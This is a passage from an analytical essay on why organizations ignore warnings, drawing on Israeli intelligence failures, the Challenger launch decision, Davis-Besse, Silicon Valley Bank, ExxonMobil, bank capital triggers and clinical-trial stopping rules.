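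Betts also puts most of the blame on leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. That fits the American presidents in Copple's account of Korea and Vietnam, but it fits Israel less well. Israeli ministers received a wrong estimate in 1973, and V.'s warning apparently stopped far below the top. Intelligence officers dismissed the warnings there. They may have had the psychology Betts describes, but a remedy aimed at presidents and prime ministers would have missed them.

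Finally, Betts argues that the usual remedies are impractical or create new problems while solving old ones. These remedies include planning for the worst case, having several advisers argue different positions, merging agencies and rewarding analysts for being right. Israel's two failures show the difficulty. In 1973 a single office made the assessment and nobody challenged its mistake, while in 2023 many offices each had some of the information and nobody combined it. Gefen wants a central point for combining it, but CIA's *enemies of intelligence*, a review of a later book by Betts, notes the objection that such centers reduce competition between analysts. An organization could avoid part of this dilemma by collecting all the reports in one place and letting several groups judge them separately, but that takes time, and the commanders had about three hours.

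Even if every premise holds, the argument shows only that some failures will always occur, not that their number is fixed. Engineers cannot prevent every dam failure, but dams fail less often when someone inspects them. The argument is useful for planning. If warnings will sometimes fail, a sound plan cannot depend on receiving one. Israel's plans depended on a warning in 1973 and again in 2023, when it kept only a small force on the Gaza border.

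### Appointed dissenters

One remedy on Betts's list is devil's advocacy, which means assigning someone to argue against the prevailing view. Israel adopted it after 1973, when it set up a small unit in military intelligence to challenge the assessments of other departments. The unit is known by an Aramaic phrase meaning "on the contrary." Zeira had been able to ignore the doubters on his staff because none of them had a recognized right to a hearing, which an assigned devil's advocate would have.

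The unit did not prevent the surprise of 2023. The Jerusalem Post describes it as small and almost powerless by then. In the weeks before the attack, the army also set up "red teams," groups told to question its assumptions about Hamas, including the belief that Hamas was deterred. They reported at the end of September, with further conclusions due in November, and largely agreed that Hamas's leader was acting pragmatically and did not want to escalate.

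This is one case, and the red teams had only a few weeks, but it shows that appointing people to disagree does not guarantee that they will. Members of a red team usually come from the same organization, read the same reports and have worked under the same assumption. Some officers who reviewed the captured plan did not know that Israel had found its core in 2018. A red team that did not know this would have had less reason to suspect a long-term project.

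When appointed dissenters do object, listeners have a reason to discount them. Suppose that 5 percent of an agency's assessments are wrong, and that a devil's advocate objects to 90 percent of the wrong assessments and 80 percent of the right ones. An objection then raises the chance that an assessment is wrong from 5 percent to only about 5.6 percent. Now suppose that analysts like V., who object unasked, object to 30 percent of wrong assessments and 3 percent of right ones. Their objection raises the chance to about 34 percent. The figures are invented, but the difference would exist wherever appointed dissenters object almost regardless of the evidence.

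So a manager learns little from the devil's advocate's disagreement alone. The advocate has to find something useful, such as a forgotten report or an observation that the prevailing view cannot explain, and that requires access to everything and enough time. An appointed dissenter can also help dissenters without that role by taking up a warning like V.'s and making a senior officer answer it. Hanauer and Connell found that Israeli intelligence had few formal methods for including alternative views, which left its dissenters outside the process.

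The army has since decided to expand the unit to the size of a brigade, and it is supposed to check nearly all the work of the analysts and of Unit 8200. A large unit that objects to everything could become as easy to ignore as a small one. The inquiry recommended strengthening the unit but put more weight on hiring people with broader education and on keeping specialists in their posts longer, because officers who had followed Hamas for years might have connected the 2022 plan with earlier versions. It also proposed a post dedicated to looking for signs of a general war.

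### The "deaf effect" experiments

Researchers on business projects have tested what makes a manager listen. They use the term "deaf effect" for cases where a manager continues a failing project after someone has reported bad news about it. *What happens when internal auditors experience that managers turn a deaf ear* (Sarens and Nuijten, 2016) collects 11 cases involving computer projects from internal auditors, who are employees who check their own company's work. It sorts the managers into those who did not hear the warning, those who ignored it and those who overruled it.

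The auditors chose cases they remembered well, and the managers did not give their side, so the collection cannot show how often auditors were right. Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers write the warning. According to Sarens and Nuijten, an earlier experiment with students found that participants were more likely to continue when the auditor had little credibility, for example because of a reputation for crying wolf. Another experiment found some evidence that messengers were at a disadvantage when reporting to executives was not part of their job. V. had the same disadvantage, since interpreting intelligence was not part of her job.

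A later experiment tested whether top management's support for internal auditors makes managers listen to them. In *Does the Organization Power through Top Management Support help Internal Auditors*, 93 postgraduate accounting students at a Belgian university imagined being a senior executive at an insurance company. In the scenario, they had taken over a prestigious computer project that would let citizens see all their pension information, and the company expected to gain 60 million euros if it offered the service first. An internal auditor, Mr. Johnson, then reported serious problems and recommended changing course. The students said whether they would continue as planned.

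The researchers varied two facts about Mr. Johnson and randomly assigned each student to one of the four combinations. He was described either as a trusted partner who helped projects succeed or as an opponent who liked to expose failures. The executive board was described as either following up personally on auditors' recommendations or ignoring them. The analysis covered 78 students, after 15 were excluded for unclear or incomplete answers.

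| Factor | Effect on the decision to continue | Share of the variation in decisions it added |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor seen as a partner, not an opponent | Significantly less likely to continue | 16% |
| Strong backing from the board | No significant overall effect | 0% |
| The two in combination | Backing helped only when the auditor was seen as an opponent | 4% |

The board's backing made students more likely to heed Mr. Johnson when they saw him as an opponent, but it seemed to make them slightly less likely to heed him when they saw him as a partner. The researchers had expected backing to help in both cases. They suggest that stressing the board's close attention may have made students think about losses, which can lead people to take more risks.

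The effect of the relationship is the firmest result, and an earlier study found the same pattern among students and working professionals. The result for the board's backing is much less certain. Each of the four groups had only about 20 students, and the combined effect was barely statistically significant. The students also rated a backed partner as more powerful than a backed opponent, although both had the same support from the board, so the two groups may have perceived different amounts of backing.

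The participants' inexperience further limits the findings. They were 22.6 years old on average, had about three months of work experience, and answered in the last 20 minutes of a class. None of them had spent years on the project, promised it to a board, or stood to lose a bonus if it stopped. A real executive would know the auditor from past dealings, but the students had only a paragraph that indicated in capital letters whether to trust him, which probably exaggerates the effect. Students can help show whether a factor matters, but they are poor evidence of how much it matters to a manager whose career is at stake.

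With those limits, the experiment suggests that people who give warnings should build trust before they need it, and that support from senior leaders matters most for those whose job makes them unpopular, such as devil's advocates. Israel's unit had little power behind it. But an auditor who has worked hard to be seen as a partner has something to lose by bringing bad news, and may soften it as Nokia's middle managers did.

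## Weighing a warning against schedule, money and reputation

The Israeli officers who set V.'s reports aside thought she was wrong. A warning can also fail after the people in charge accept that it may be right, because acting on it would delay a launch, idle a power plant or cut a bank's profits. The outcome then depends heavily on which side has the burden of proof.

### The burden of proof

The burden of proof determines whether an activity stops until the people who want to continue show that it is safe, or continues until the people who want to stop show that it is dangerous. This matters mainly when the evidence is thin, as it usually is for rare disasters.

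Before Challenger's final launch, on January 28, 1986, NASA had flown its space shuttles 24 times without losing a crew. Suppose managers would accept at most a 1 percent chance of disaster per flight. Engineers could not prove from this record that the chance was higher, since a perfectly safe shuttle would have the same record. Managers could not prove that it was lower either. A shuttle with a 12 percent chance of disaster would survive 24 flights about one time in 20, so by the usual statistical standard the record rules out only chances above about 12 percent. Showing that the chance was below 1 percent would take 299 flights without a loss. If this record were the only evidence, the decision to launch would therefore depend on which side had to prove its case.

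The standard of proof also matters. If the person giving a warning must show that a danger is certain, rather than likely or possible, almost any activity can continue. Neither requiring proof of danger nor requiring proof of safety suits every case. A company that had to prove all 1,000 of its dams safe beyond doubt would have to drain them all. Requiring proof of safety makes most sense when a failure would be catastrophic and a delay would do little harm.

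### Nine years of concern about a joint

Each shuttle took off with two solid-fuel booster rockets, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. A pair of thin rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments against the burning gas inside. The official inquiry, the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), found that engineers had objected to these joints since 1977.

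In a pressure test that year, the metal on either side of a joint bent apart when it should have pressed together, which loosened the seal. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which supervised the boosters, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable." He also drafted two memos that his branch chief signed. The 1978 memo said proper sealing was mandatory to prevent leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure." The commission found no reply to either memo.

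Thiokol and NASA had expected hot gas would never touch the O-rings. It did, and over the next few years they accepted more and more damage to them.

| Flight | What engineers found afterward | How Thiokol and NASA responded |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded an O-ring by 0.053 inches | Nobody reported it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and that a ring would still seal after losing 0.095 |
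| January 1985, the coldest launch so far | Gas had blown past a first ring and heated the second | Thiokol called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| April 1985 | In a joint at the nozzle, the first ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the second had eroded | Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight |

A launch constraint formally bars flights until someone solves a problem or justifies going ahead. The senior officials who approved launches did not know about this one. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. When the commission asked a Thiokol manager why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall staff then entered the problem as closed, by mistake according to Mulloy, so it was not listed as an open constraint in the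 review for Challenger's flight.

Meanwhile, Thiokol's engineers were becoming more worried. They had tested how quickly an O-ring springs back when the metal moves away from it. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. In a real joint, the second ring would reliably seal only in roughly the first sixth of a second after ignition.

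On July 31, 1985, the engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, that a failure in a joint between motor segments could cause a catastrophe and "loss of human life." He asked for a team to solve the problem, and Thiokol set one up in August. By October, the manager Robert Ebeling had written a memo that began with the word "HELP!" and reported that the company was obstructing the team. Ebeling thought Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had a solution. When the commission asked whether he had said so, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

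These memos named a specific harm, but most asked for a redesign or more staff, which management could agree to while the shuttle kept flying.

### The night before the launch

On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F for Challenger's launch the next morning. The forecast alarmed Thiokol's engineers, and in a first call that afternoon the company suggested delaying the launch until noon or later, according to the Rogers Commission. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, proposed alerting Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, decided against it.

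A second call began at 8:45 p.m. Lund recommended not launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F, their temperature on the coldest previous flight. NASA's managers objected. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past O-rings on a flight at 75°F. When the managers asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that it might force NASA to wait until April.

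Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued again for a delay, using a sketch of the joint and photographs of the soot. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer argued for launching. Jerald Mason, the senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision. When the call resumed, they said the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

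Neither Aldrich nor the launch director heard about the objections. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. The Rogers Commission concluded that the seals in a joint of the right booster had failed.

The evidence had barely changed during the half hour. Mason said one test had become clearer, in which O-rings with pieces cut out of them still sealed. The larger change was in the burden of proof. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall it was ready to fly, but on this night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He did not notice the reversal until days later. Boisjoly described it the same way. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that proof of failure was impossible because earlier O-rings had leaked without failing completely. Under NASA's usual rule, inconclusive data would have been a reason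 to wait.

### What the full record showed

That night the managers looked at the temperatures of the seven flights on which O-rings in the joints between segments had suffered heat damage: 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. The list shows no clear pattern. They did not compare these flights with the ones that had come back undamaged. The Rogers Commission later did, and the difference between the two groups is obvious even from a count. The count here leaves out one flight whose boosters sank.

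| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 19 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the four coldest flights would all have been among the seven damaged ones only about once in 250 times. NASA had raised the air pressure in its leak test in early 1984, which made damage more common, and all four cold flights came after that. Even so, among the 15 flights after the change, damage occurred on all four cold ones and only two of the 11 warmer ones.

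The best-known reanalysis is *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), which a University of Waterloo teaching sheet uses to show the danger of judging a trend from part of the data. In it, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley fitted a logistic regression, a curve that gives the chance of damage at each temperature, to the 23 flights with known results. They also estimated the chance that a damaged joint would fail completely. At 31°F, the temperature of Challenger's O-rings, they put the chance of catastrophic failure at 13 percent or more. Waiting until the joints reached 60°F would have cut it to about 2 percent.

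On those figures, postponing the launch would have reduced the risk by 11 percentage points. If losing the shuttle cost $2 billion, not counting the seven lives, waiting was worth about $220 million, far more than a delay of a day or two would have cost. Mulloy feared missing the rest of the winter, but that was a weak objection to Thiokol's first suggestion, which was to wait until that afternoon.

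The 13 percent figure deserves some caution because it extends the curve 22 degrees below the coldest flight, and the statisticians already knew that the cold had destroyed the shuttle. The simple count has neither problem. Boisjoly could not have calculated the chance of disaster by hand that evening, but somebody could have said that every flight below 65°F had suffered damage and that most of the others had not. That would probably have been harder to dismiss than a general concern about cold rubber.

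### Normalized damage or a knowing gamble

The sociologist Diane Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the disaster's tenth anniversary, gives the most influential explanation of why NASA kept flying. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses it alongside other views. Each time a booster came back with damage that the design did not allow for, engineers and managers analyzed it, found a reason to think there was still enough margin, and recorded it as an acceptable risk. They then compared the next flight's damage with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, and it did not require anyone to break a rule or decide to endanger the crew.

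Others think the managers knew the danger and took a chance. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, the Rogers Commission believed that the joints were dangerous and that the responsible managers on both sides knew or should have known it. The commission also found that Thiokol reversed its recommendation "to accommodate a major customer." Feynman compared continuing to fly with damaged O-rings to Russian roulette, in which each survival makes the next attempt seem safer.

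Managers can know that a joint might fail and still consider it reasonable to fly because they think failure is very unlikely. In an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman wrote that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Managers who sincerely believed the lower figure badly underestimated the danger to the crew, but they did not knowingly accept a high risk.

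Some of the evidence supports Vaughan. The engineers had taken part in accepting the damage. Boisjoly's main chart that night was one he had used earlier to explain why the shuttle could keep flying. Allan McDonald, the Thiokol manager who argued with Mulloy for a delay, had himself written the December memo asking NASA to close the O-ring problem. Hardy also said he would not overrule Thiokol, which is hard to reconcile with a determination to launch whatever the risk.

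Gradual acceptance also helps explain why the burden of proof shifted. The engineers had agreed for two years that O-ring damage was tolerable, so they seemed to be contradicting themselves, and NASA's managers asked them to justify the change. But their earlier conclusions came from flights at 53°F and above, so they gave no reason to accept a launch at 31°F, which nobody had tried.

Vaughan's explanation fits Marshall's managers better than Thiokol's. Thiokol's managers had agreed with their engineers until NASA, their customer, objected. The NASA contract was originally worth an estimated $800 million, and Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that NASA might give the work to a competitor. Mason testified that NASA's remarks made little difference to his thinking. He may have believed that, but he had an obvious interest in finding the new argument persuasive.

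### Davis-Besse and the demand for absolute proof

Regulators can also shift the burden of proof, even when the law doesn't require them to. Early in 2001, engineers at the Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of the tubes, called nozzles, that pass through a reactor's lid. If such a crack went all the way around, the pressure inside the reactor could eject the nozzle and release the cooling water. In August the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait.

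FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to delay an inspection until the plant refueled on March 30, 2002. According to the NRC's Office of the Inspector General (2002), in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head*, inspections at all six other reactors of the same make had found cracks. In November 2001, the NRC's director of reactor regulation sent his superiors a draft order to shut the plant down, with a memo calling operation beyond December 31 without an inspection "unacceptable." The agency's lawyers had no objection.

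After learning of the draft, FirstEnergy offered to shut down on February 16, run the reactor slightly cooler and assign an extra operator. About a dozen NRC staff members met on November 28 to discuss the offer, and a manager asked them to vote twice. In the first vote, three people voted to issue the order rather than accept the offer. They then voted on whether they thought a nozzle would be ejected, or another serious event would occur, before February 16. Everyone agreed this was unlikely, and the director dropped the order.

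The two questions set different burdens of proof. A person who was not satisfied that the plant was safe could have voted for the order without believing that the plant would probably have an accident within weeks.

Federal rules let the NRC act whenever it lacks "reasonable assurance" that a plant is safe. But many staff members told the inspector general they would not act without proof that a plant was definitely breaking the rules. The inspector general's report concluded that the agency had informally set "an unreasonably high burden of requiring absolute proof of a safety problem." Only an inspection could provide that proof, and the plant had to shut down before anyone could inspect it. Columbia's engineers faced the same difficulty when managers asked them to show that photographs of the damage were necessary.

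The deadline proved hard to defend. Staff had chosen December 31 mainly for convenience, and aides to the NRC's commissioners asked why January 5 would be any more dangerous. It would have been at most slightly more dangerous. But the same objection applies to every later date, so accepting it would leave no deadline. A fixed date is needed because the danger keeps growing until there is an inspection.

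The inspector general found that the delay was also due in large part to a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. Another concern was the inspection equipment. One engineer believed that the country had only two sets, so the plant might have stood idle for weeks waiting for one. Fear of a court battle was no reason to hold back, because FirstEnergy's president had told the director that the plant would shut down voluntarily if the NRC's staff remained unconvinced.

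When the plant closed in February, inspectors found 24 cracks in five nozzles. Workers repairing them unexpectedly found that boric acid from leaked reactor cooling water had eaten a cavity the size of a pineapple through the thick steel of the lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick remained there, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit agency. The lining had begun to bulge and crack. If it had given way and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

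The NRC's commissioners rejected most of the inspector general's findings. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, their chairman, Meserve (2003), replied that the expert staff had unanimously seen no significant safety concern in a short delay, and that the cracks matched the size and type they had predicted. He said that orders did not require absolute proof, and that it was unfair to judge the staff by corrosion they had not known about.

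Meserve is right that the cavity does not show the warning about cracks was accurate. Only one crack ran around a nozzle, it was little more than an inch long, and it had not gone through the wall. The cavity had probably been growing for years, so six weeks made little difference to its size. But his defense depends on the quality of the staff's analysis, and the staff did not write a full explanation of it for a year. GAO could not tell whether the decision was reasonable. Its consultants found that the NRC had underestimated the risk, and that even the low estimate was above the level the agency generally accepted. The NRC (2004) complained that a draft of GAO's report was unbalanced.

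The cavity supports requiring proof of safety more than it supports the warning itself. An operator who has to show that a reactor lid is sound must look at the whole lid and may find a hazard nobody suspected. If the regulator has to prove a danger instead, it can only argue about those it already knows of.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the changed assumption

At Silicon Valley Bank, the evidence of danger was a number from the bank's own risk model. The bank took in a large volume of deposits when interest rates were low and put much of the money into long-term securities, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). Such securities lose value when rates rise, and depositors can withdraw their money at any time. The bank therefore estimated how much of its net worth a rise in rates would destroy, and its board set limits on the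 risk.

The Federal Reserve's 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure found that the bank had exceeded its long-term limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, as rates were rising, the bank responded by changing its model's assumption about how long customers would keep their money on deposit. This lowered the measured risk without reducing the actual risk. The bank also removed hedges that would have protected it against higher rates.

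An invented bank shows how the change works. It has $100 billion in securities, $90 billion in deposits and $10 billion of net worth. The securities have a duration of 5 years, which means that they lose about 5 percent of their value for each percentage point that rates rise. Deposits have a duration too, because cheap deposits become more valuable to a bank when rates are high, and it depends on how long customers stay. For a rise of two points, the loss of net worth is about

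(5 × $100 billion − D × $90 billion) × 0.02

where D is the assumed duration of the deposits. If D is 3 years, the bank loses $4.6 billion, or 46 percent of its net worth. If its managers assume 4.5 years, the loss falls to $1.9 billion, or 19 percent. A bank with a limit of 25 percent would go from a serious breach to a comfortable margin without selling a single bond. But if the customers all leave at once, D is zero and the loss is $10 billion, the whole of its net worth.

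On March 8, 2023, the bank announced a loss of $1.8 billion on securities it had sold. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on March 10.

People could honestly disagree about the deposit assumption, because nobody can know in advance how long customers will stay. But the bank changed it when the old one was inconvenient. According to the Federal Reserve, the bank changed its risk assumptions in ways that lowered the measured risk instead of fully addressing the risk itself, and managers did not keep the full board adequately informed. One way to judge such a change is to ask whether the managers would have accepted equally good evidence for an assumption that made the breach worse. The bank had also set the limit itself, unlike the capital rules that regulators enforce, so the people the limit was supposed to restrain could decide how to measure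 compliance.

Supervisors had also noticed the problem. An internal Federal Reserve report on the last quarter of 2021 recorded that the bank was over its limit, and other reports warned about interest rates throughout 2022. The Fed was reviewing its own supervision and might have preferred to blame the bank, but its inspector general also found that management had emphasized growth over controls.

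### When other people would bear the harm

The expected-loss rule counts the whole loss, whoever suffers it. The person with the decision right may count only their own share. If s is that share, a purely self-interested manager acts when

p × s × L × r > C

Suppose a dam failure would cost $1 billion, but $950 million of that would fall on a town that could not recover it from the owner, leaving the owner with 5 percent of the loss. As before, lowering the reservoir costs $10 million and prevents 80 percent of the loss. The chance of failure at which the owner breaks even by lowering it rises from 1.25 percent to 25 percent. An owner who believed the engineer's estimate of 8 percent would therefore keep the reservoir full, and stronger evidence for that estimate would not change the decision.

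ExxonMobil's climate research is a clear example of accurate forecasts of a harm that would fall mainly on others. *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the projections the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that followed. Depending on the method, 63 to 83 percent of the projections were accurate. On average they predicted 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, which matched the forecasts of academic and government scientists. This agreement matters more than the later temperatures because it shows the projections were well supported when the company received them.

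James Black, an Exxon scientist, came close to giving a warning in the sense used here. In 1978 he told the company's managers that hard decisions about energy might become critical within five to ten years. Yet the company continued to stress the uncertainty about climate change in public for decades. As late as 2015 its chief executive, Rex Tillerson, told shareholders that climate models were not very good. ExxonMobil rejects the accusation that it knew the truth and misled the public.

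Exxon's decision to keep selling oil is partly defensible. If it had cut production alone, its competitors would probably have supplied most of the difference, so r, the share of the harm that acting would prevent, was small. This does not excuse what Exxon told the public. Candor from the largest American oil company would have hurt the company somewhat, but might have influenced governments, whose decisions affected the whole industry.

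Self-interest explains the other cases less well. Marshall's managers had no reason to want a disaster that grounded the shuttle for more than two and a half years and ended careers, so they probably misjudged the risk. The same is largely true of TEPCO's executives, since the flood ruined their company. FirstEnergy saved some money by delaying, but its plant then stood idle for two years. It did more than misjudge the risk, though, since in 2006 its nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million to settle a criminal case and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC. Silicon Valley Bank's executives also lost heavily, but they had been reporting higher profits until then, and managers can give a harm that is years away as little weight as one that falls on strangers.

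Better data, such as a table that includes the undamaged flights, may persuade people who misjudge a risk. When the people deciding would not suffer the harm, they need a reason to care about it, such as liability, or someone outside the company needs the authority to stop them.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell which problem an organization has, because managers in both situations say that the evidence is uncertain. One clue is what they do to protect their own property. In 1996, engineers were planning a gas project off Nova Scotia for a group of companies that included Mobil and Exxon's Canadian affiliate. They allowed for half a meter of sea-level rise due to global warming, the Los Angeles Times reported in 2015.

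## Agreeing the response before the warning arrives

In most of the cases so far, managers decided how much evidence they needed after the warning had arrived. By then they knew what they would lose by acting, such as a launch or six weeks of electricity sales, while the harm was only a possibility. Some organizations try to avoid this by choosing a trigger and its response in advance, when the loss and the harm are both hypothetical.

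If a dam's owner and engineer agree in August that the operator will lower the reservoir when seepage passes 50 liters a minute, nobody has to prove in March that the dam is failing before the operator acts. The agreement also saves time, because the operator can test the valve and talk to the farmers beforehand. If the owner keeps the reservoir full anyway, colleagues and regulators can see that the owner broke the agreement.

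Responses agreed in advance are rigid. Melting snow might push a sound dam's seepage past the limit and trigger the response unnecessarily, while a hazard that nobody thought of has no trigger. A rule about cracked nozzles would not have covered the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

### The four choices in a trigger

Whoever writes a trigger has to choose what to measure, who measures it, what follows and who may override the response.

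The flow at the dam's weir is a good measure because two people who read it will get the same number. "Signs of distress" would cover more hazards, but people would often disagree about whether they had appeared. The limit also has to leave enough time to act. If the dam could fail two days after the flow reaches 200 liters a minute, and lowering the reservoir takes five days, a limit of 200 is too high, however accurate the weir is.

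An operator whose bonus depends on water sales has an incentive to read the weir on dry days, when the flow is lower. An outside inspector lacks that incentive but visits less often. The response also needs to be specific. "Lower the reservoir by two meters within five days" leaves little room for interpretation, whereas an owner could satisfy "consider appropriate measures" by holding a meeting.

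The hardest choice is who, if anyone, can override the trigger. If nobody can, the owner will lose water whenever the snow melts quickly. If the director can do it alone and without giving a reason, the trigger is only a suggestion. The owner could require the engineer's written agreement for any override, but then the engineer will come under pressure to sign.

### Capital rules for American banks

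Many American savings institutions failed in the 1980s, and critics blamed regulators for acting too late. In 1991 Congress responded with a system called prompt corrective action, which depends on a bank's capital. Capital is roughly a bank's assets minus its debts, and it absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the federal fund that insures them. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), an audit of the system, describes five capital categories. A bank that falls short on any one capital ratio drops to the lower category.

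| Category | Capital as a share of assets, weighted by risk | Capital as a share of all assets | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 5% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | Regulators can limit deposits the bank obtains through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | The bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
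| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | Regulators can have managers dismissed |
| Critically undercapitalized | Any | 2% or less, by a stricter definition of capital | Regulators generally must close the bank within 90 days |

The figures matter because the law is less precise. The U.S. Code defines a significantly undercapitalized bank only as one "significantly below the required minimum level," and regulators supplied the 6 and 3 percent figures. Banks calculate their own capital and report it every quarter. Examiners check the reports, and another provision of the Code, *Accounting objectives, standards, and requirements*, calls for accounting rules that accurately reflect capital. Regulators can also move a bank to a lower category for unsafe practices, so much of their discretion is the power to be stricter.

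The financial crisis that began in 2007 was the first severe test of the rules. From 2006 through September 2010, 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories and 270 of them failed. All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money, with a median loss of 27.7 percent of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without falling into those categories, and their median loss was 29.1 percent. After allowing for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that the rules had reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

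The main problem was that capital falls late. Suppose a bank has $100 million in assets and $6 million of capital, and borrowers stop repaying $10 million of its loans, half of which the bank will eventually recover. Until it records the $5 million loss, its capital is still 6 percent of assets and looks healthy. Afterward it has $1 million of capital against $95 million in assets, or about 1 percent, and drops from the highest of the five categories to the lowest. Something similar often happened in the crisis. Nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalized for two quarters or less, and 108 of the 270 were already in one of the two lowest categories when the first action under the rules came.

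Other measures showed trouble earlier. At the end of 2007, troubled loans and repossessed property made up 3.2 percent of assets at banks that later failed, compared with 1 percent at healthy ones, and most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010. GAO took this measure from research published in the 1990s, so it is less likely to look good only in hindsight.

A better measure would not have been enough, though, because regulators usually knew about the trouble. Of 252 failed banks, 82.5 percent had been on a watch list within two years of failing, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Regulators could have acted, but often waited. Among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received no enforcement action until the last 180 days. Another part of the 1991 law allows but doesn't require regulators to demand a plan from a bank with bad loans or poor management,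 and they had made little use of it. By contrast, Federal Reserve OIG (2011), a joint review by inspectors general, found that regulators had applied the mandatory capital rules appropriately, and that part of the problem was the rules' dependence on capital.

This suggests adding an earlier mandatory trigger. In *Clock's Running Out to Fix Prompt Corrective Action*, Kupiec cites an estimate that the fund would have lost over 25 percent less if regulators had closed banks within 90 days of their capital becoming too thin to cover their bad assets. That estimate assumes banks would have behaved the same under the new rule, which is unlikely. In the 1990s regulators tried to make capital requirements reflect loan concentration but could not find a reliable measure of it. An earlier trigger would also disrupt more banks that would have survived.

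Losses at failed banks may also understate what the rules achieve, because they leave out banks that raised money in time. Officials told GAO that banks hold extra capital to stay clear of the limits, and that the rules help state regulators close a bank when others are pressing them to wait.

### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Bank regulators tended to act too late, but doctors running a clinical trial can act too early. A typical trial randomly assigns patients to a new treatment or a placebo. If the treatment seems to be working halfway through, continuing may deny the placebo group an effective treatment, but stopping may lead doctors to prescribe something that barely works if the early results are a fluke.

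Many trials leave the judgment about stopping early to an independent data monitoring committee, which examines the results as they accumulate. According to *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial*, a plan for a study of trials that stop early, the committee typically includes experts in medicine and statistics. It has to consider future patients as well as those in the trial, and whether stopping would leave harmful side effects undiscovered.

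The committee usually works with a stopping boundary, set before the trial starts. By the usual standard, a difference between the groups is significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 percent of the time. This corresponds to a z-value of 1.96, meaning a difference 1.96 times its standard error. But a committee that applies this standard both halfway through and at the end gives a useless drug two chances to appear effective, which raises the risk of a false positive to about 8 percent. The O'Brien-Fleming boundary keeps the overall risk at 5 percent. It requires a z-value of about 2.78 at the halfway point, which a useless drug would reach only about once in 185 trials, and one slightly above 1.96 at the end.

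The boundary limits how often a useless drug passes, but it doesn't prevent overestimates of a drug's benefit. A trial of a moderately effective drug will cross the boundary early mainly if chance has made the drug look better than it is. *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early* (Liu and Garrison, 2022) measured this by simulating a million trials. The simulation was modeled on a real trial of about 500 people taking warfarin, a blood thinner, or a placebo, and assumed that half of all drugs had no effect.

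About 47,000 of the simulated trials crossed the boundary. In these, the drug appeared to reduce the risk by a median of 55 percent, while the median true reduction was 39 percent. The typical overestimate was 15 percentage points, compared with 5 points in trials that ran to their planned end and found a benefit. A much stricter boundary still left an overestimate of 11 points, but large trials, which had more data, overestimated the benefit by only about 2 points when they stopped early. The boundary nearly always avoided the worst mistake, since the drug was actually harmful in fewer than 1 percent of the trials that stopped.

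Real trials show a similar pattern. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that stopped early with 424 trials that addressed the same 63 questions but didn't stop early. The relative risk, which is the risk with the treatment divided by the risk without it, was on average 0.71 times as large in the trials that stopped early. If the other trials showed a 20 percent reduction in risk, those that stopped early would typically show a reduction of about 43 percent. For 39 of the 63 questions, the other trials taken together found no significant benefit.

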